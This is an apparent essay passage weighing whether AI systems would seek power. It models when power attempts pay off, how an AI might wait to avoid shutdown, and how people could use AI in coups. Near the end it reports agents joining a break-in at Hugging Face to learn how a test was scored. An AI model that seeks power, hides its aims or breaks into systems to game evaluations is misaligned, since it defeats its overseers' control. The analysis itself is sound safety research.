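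Tarsney measures how good an outcome is for the system on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that absolute power is worth 1, the present situation is worth s, and a failed attempt to gain power is worth f. A system that maximizes its expected value should make the attempt if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p > (s − f) / (1 − f)

If success is worth 1 and failure 0.2, seeking power is worthwhile for a nearly satisfied system (s = 0.9) only if its chance of success is above 87.5%, but the threshold falls to 12.5% for a system that finds its situation poor (s = 0.3). To predict what a system will do, we therefore need to know how content it is, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be, not just that power is useful.

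### What a power-seeking agent would have to do

Judging from the human studies, five behaviors seem necessary for gaining power over a long period. The table lists them, with the strength of the evidence for each.

| Behavior | Human evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Keep seeking openings | Finnish men who wanted to lead at about 18 were more likely to run for office later | Strong for running, modest for winning |
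| Hold a goal for years | Grit predicts who finishes hard courses, but steady interests predict little | Weak, since no study followed an ambition for decades |
| Try again after defeat and learn from it | Repeated attempts give more chances, and the gaps between failures shortened among people who later succeeded | Moderate for trying again, weaker for learning |
| Win allies | Alliance-building and concern for others went with power at work, and cooperative students gained influence over a year | Moderate |
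| Show restraint when force would cost support | Disagreeable students had no more power about 14 years later, as aggression and lack of generosity offset each other | Fairly strong that hostility brings no advantage, weak that restraint itself helps |

An AI system that only answers requests does not seek opportunities to gain influence, however capable it is. To seek them, it would have to act without instructions or have a task broad enough to include gaining influence, such as increasing a company's profits by any legal means.

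Holding a goal for years could be easier or harder for software than for people. Bostrom points out that software can copy itself, so preserving its goal may matter more to it than preserving any particular copy. Gallow describes a tendency to preserve desires, which gives some support to the idea that software would try to keep its goal. In a simple version of his example, a system can get either of two prizes if it keeps its desires, but only one of those prizes if it changes its desires. If it is equally likely to value any of the three resulting outcomes most, it will keep its desires two thirds of the time.

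Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that a system can choose means rationally without preserving its goals. Developers also retrain and replace their models often, so a lasting goal would have to survive changes that few human ambitions face.

Persistence helps only if one can try again after failing. A defeated candidate can usually run in the next election, but people may shut down an AI system that they catch trying to take power. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success and a 30% chance of ending in shutdown, and the system can try again otherwise. Its chance of ever succeeding is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.30), or 25%, however persistent it is. A candidate who had the same 10% chance in each election and could always run again would have an 88% chance of winning at least once in 20 tries. An AI system that understood this would have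 reason to wait for a better opportunity, so a lack of failed attempts would not prove that it had no interest in power.

Allies and restraint help an agent only while it needs other people. A manager who bullies colleagues loses their help, but an AI that could do their work itself would lose much less. The evidence that cooperation helps people succeed therefore applies best to AI systems that still depend on people to run their computers, sign contracts and carry out their plans.

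### Why human correlations say little about AI

Every candidate in the Finnish elections could legally hold office, own property and sign contracts, so the data cannot show how much these abilities matter. An AI system without them would have to work through people who had them.

AI systems could also have advantages that no human has. One executive may work 80 hours a week, twice as many as another. Ten thousand copies of a program running day and night would work 1.68 million hours a week, 42,000 times as many as an executive who works 40. No study of executives can show how that would affect a struggle for power, especially if the copies all made the same mistakes.

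Extending the human trend to an AI far more intelligent than any person is unreliable. If intelligence correlates 0.25 with power, a straight line predicts that a system 20 standard deviations above the human average in intelligence would be five standard deviations above it in power, a level that about one person in 3.5 million reaches. But the samples contain nobody near that intelligence, and the relationship might level off or become much steeper. Swedish and Finnish researchers disagree about its shape even among the top 1% of earners.

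Traits may also combine differently in AI. Disagreeable people tend to be both more aggressive and less generous, but a program could threaten one person and patiently help another, with neither behavior affecting the other. Bostrom warns that we judge differences between minds by human standards, so two people whose personalities seem very different may be similar compared with the full range of possible minds.

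The same caution applies to reassuring comparisons. Thorstad may be right that most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could do it. But no human has had a good chance of absolute power, the situation where Tarsney expects the usefulness of power to matter most.

### A person can supply the motive

An AI system may not need a wish for power if the person using it has one. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize power. They consider systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offense. They argue that leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to attempt such a coup, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

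In this scenario, the person holds the goal for years and keeps looking for openings, while the AI carries out tasks. The research on human motives then applies directly to the person, who is the dangerous part of the partnership. Leadership motivation, narcissism and Machiavellianism are all associated with interest in political office, so the people who would use AI this way are unlikely to be typical users.

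AI could also make leaders less dependent on allies. Davidson and colleagues note that even dictators today rely on soldiers and civil servants to stay in power. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers, each with an independent 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all of them obey is 12%. If obedient machines replace 18 of them, it rises to 81%. Real coups can survive some refusals, and officers influence one another, but replacing people with machines could still remove an important check on an ambitious leader.

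LeCun and Zador do not answer this concern. They accept that people will almost certainly use AI as a weapon, and say that robots will remain under human command. But the human in command could be one person whom nobody can remove. The machines' lack of ambition would then help that person, because they would never become rivals.

The leader would still have to trust the system. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who uses AI to seize power would make it easier for a system with its own goals to take that power, because few humans would be left to control it. A system could also stop the coup by refusing to help, as soldiers sometimes do.

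### Hours of assigned work and years of ambition

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. A system's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes in half of its attempts. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put this horizon at about three and a half hours for GPT-5, OpenAI's model from August 2025. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

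The time horizon measures how long the work would take a person, so a system that finishes a 16-hour task in one hour has worked toward its goal for only one hour. A 50% success rate is also low for a long project. If a system had a 50% chance of getting through each 16 hours of work and could not recover from a failure, its chance of completing a 160-hour project would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Systems that can correct their mistakes, or that have a person to restart them, would do better.

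METR's tasks come with instructions and a definition of success, whereas someone pursuing high office has to choose their own tasks, often without knowing for years whether they chose well. The time horizon therefore measures something closer to an employee's ability to finish assigned work than to ambition, and a system could become extremely good at long assignments without seeking any position.

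An assigned task can still lead a system to seek access that nobody gave it. METR's August 2026 report found that hundreds of OpenAI's agents, during a test, had joined a July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. They apparently did so mainly to learn how the test was scored. That resembles the chess robot's search for resources more than a politician's career.

To study lasting ambition, researchers could give agents a broad goal in a closed simulation and let them find their own tasks for months. They could record whether the agents kept pursuing influence after defeats, changed their methods, and turned down easier rewards. Influence should be useful for some agents' goals and not for others', to show whether agents seek it only as a means or regardless of their goal.
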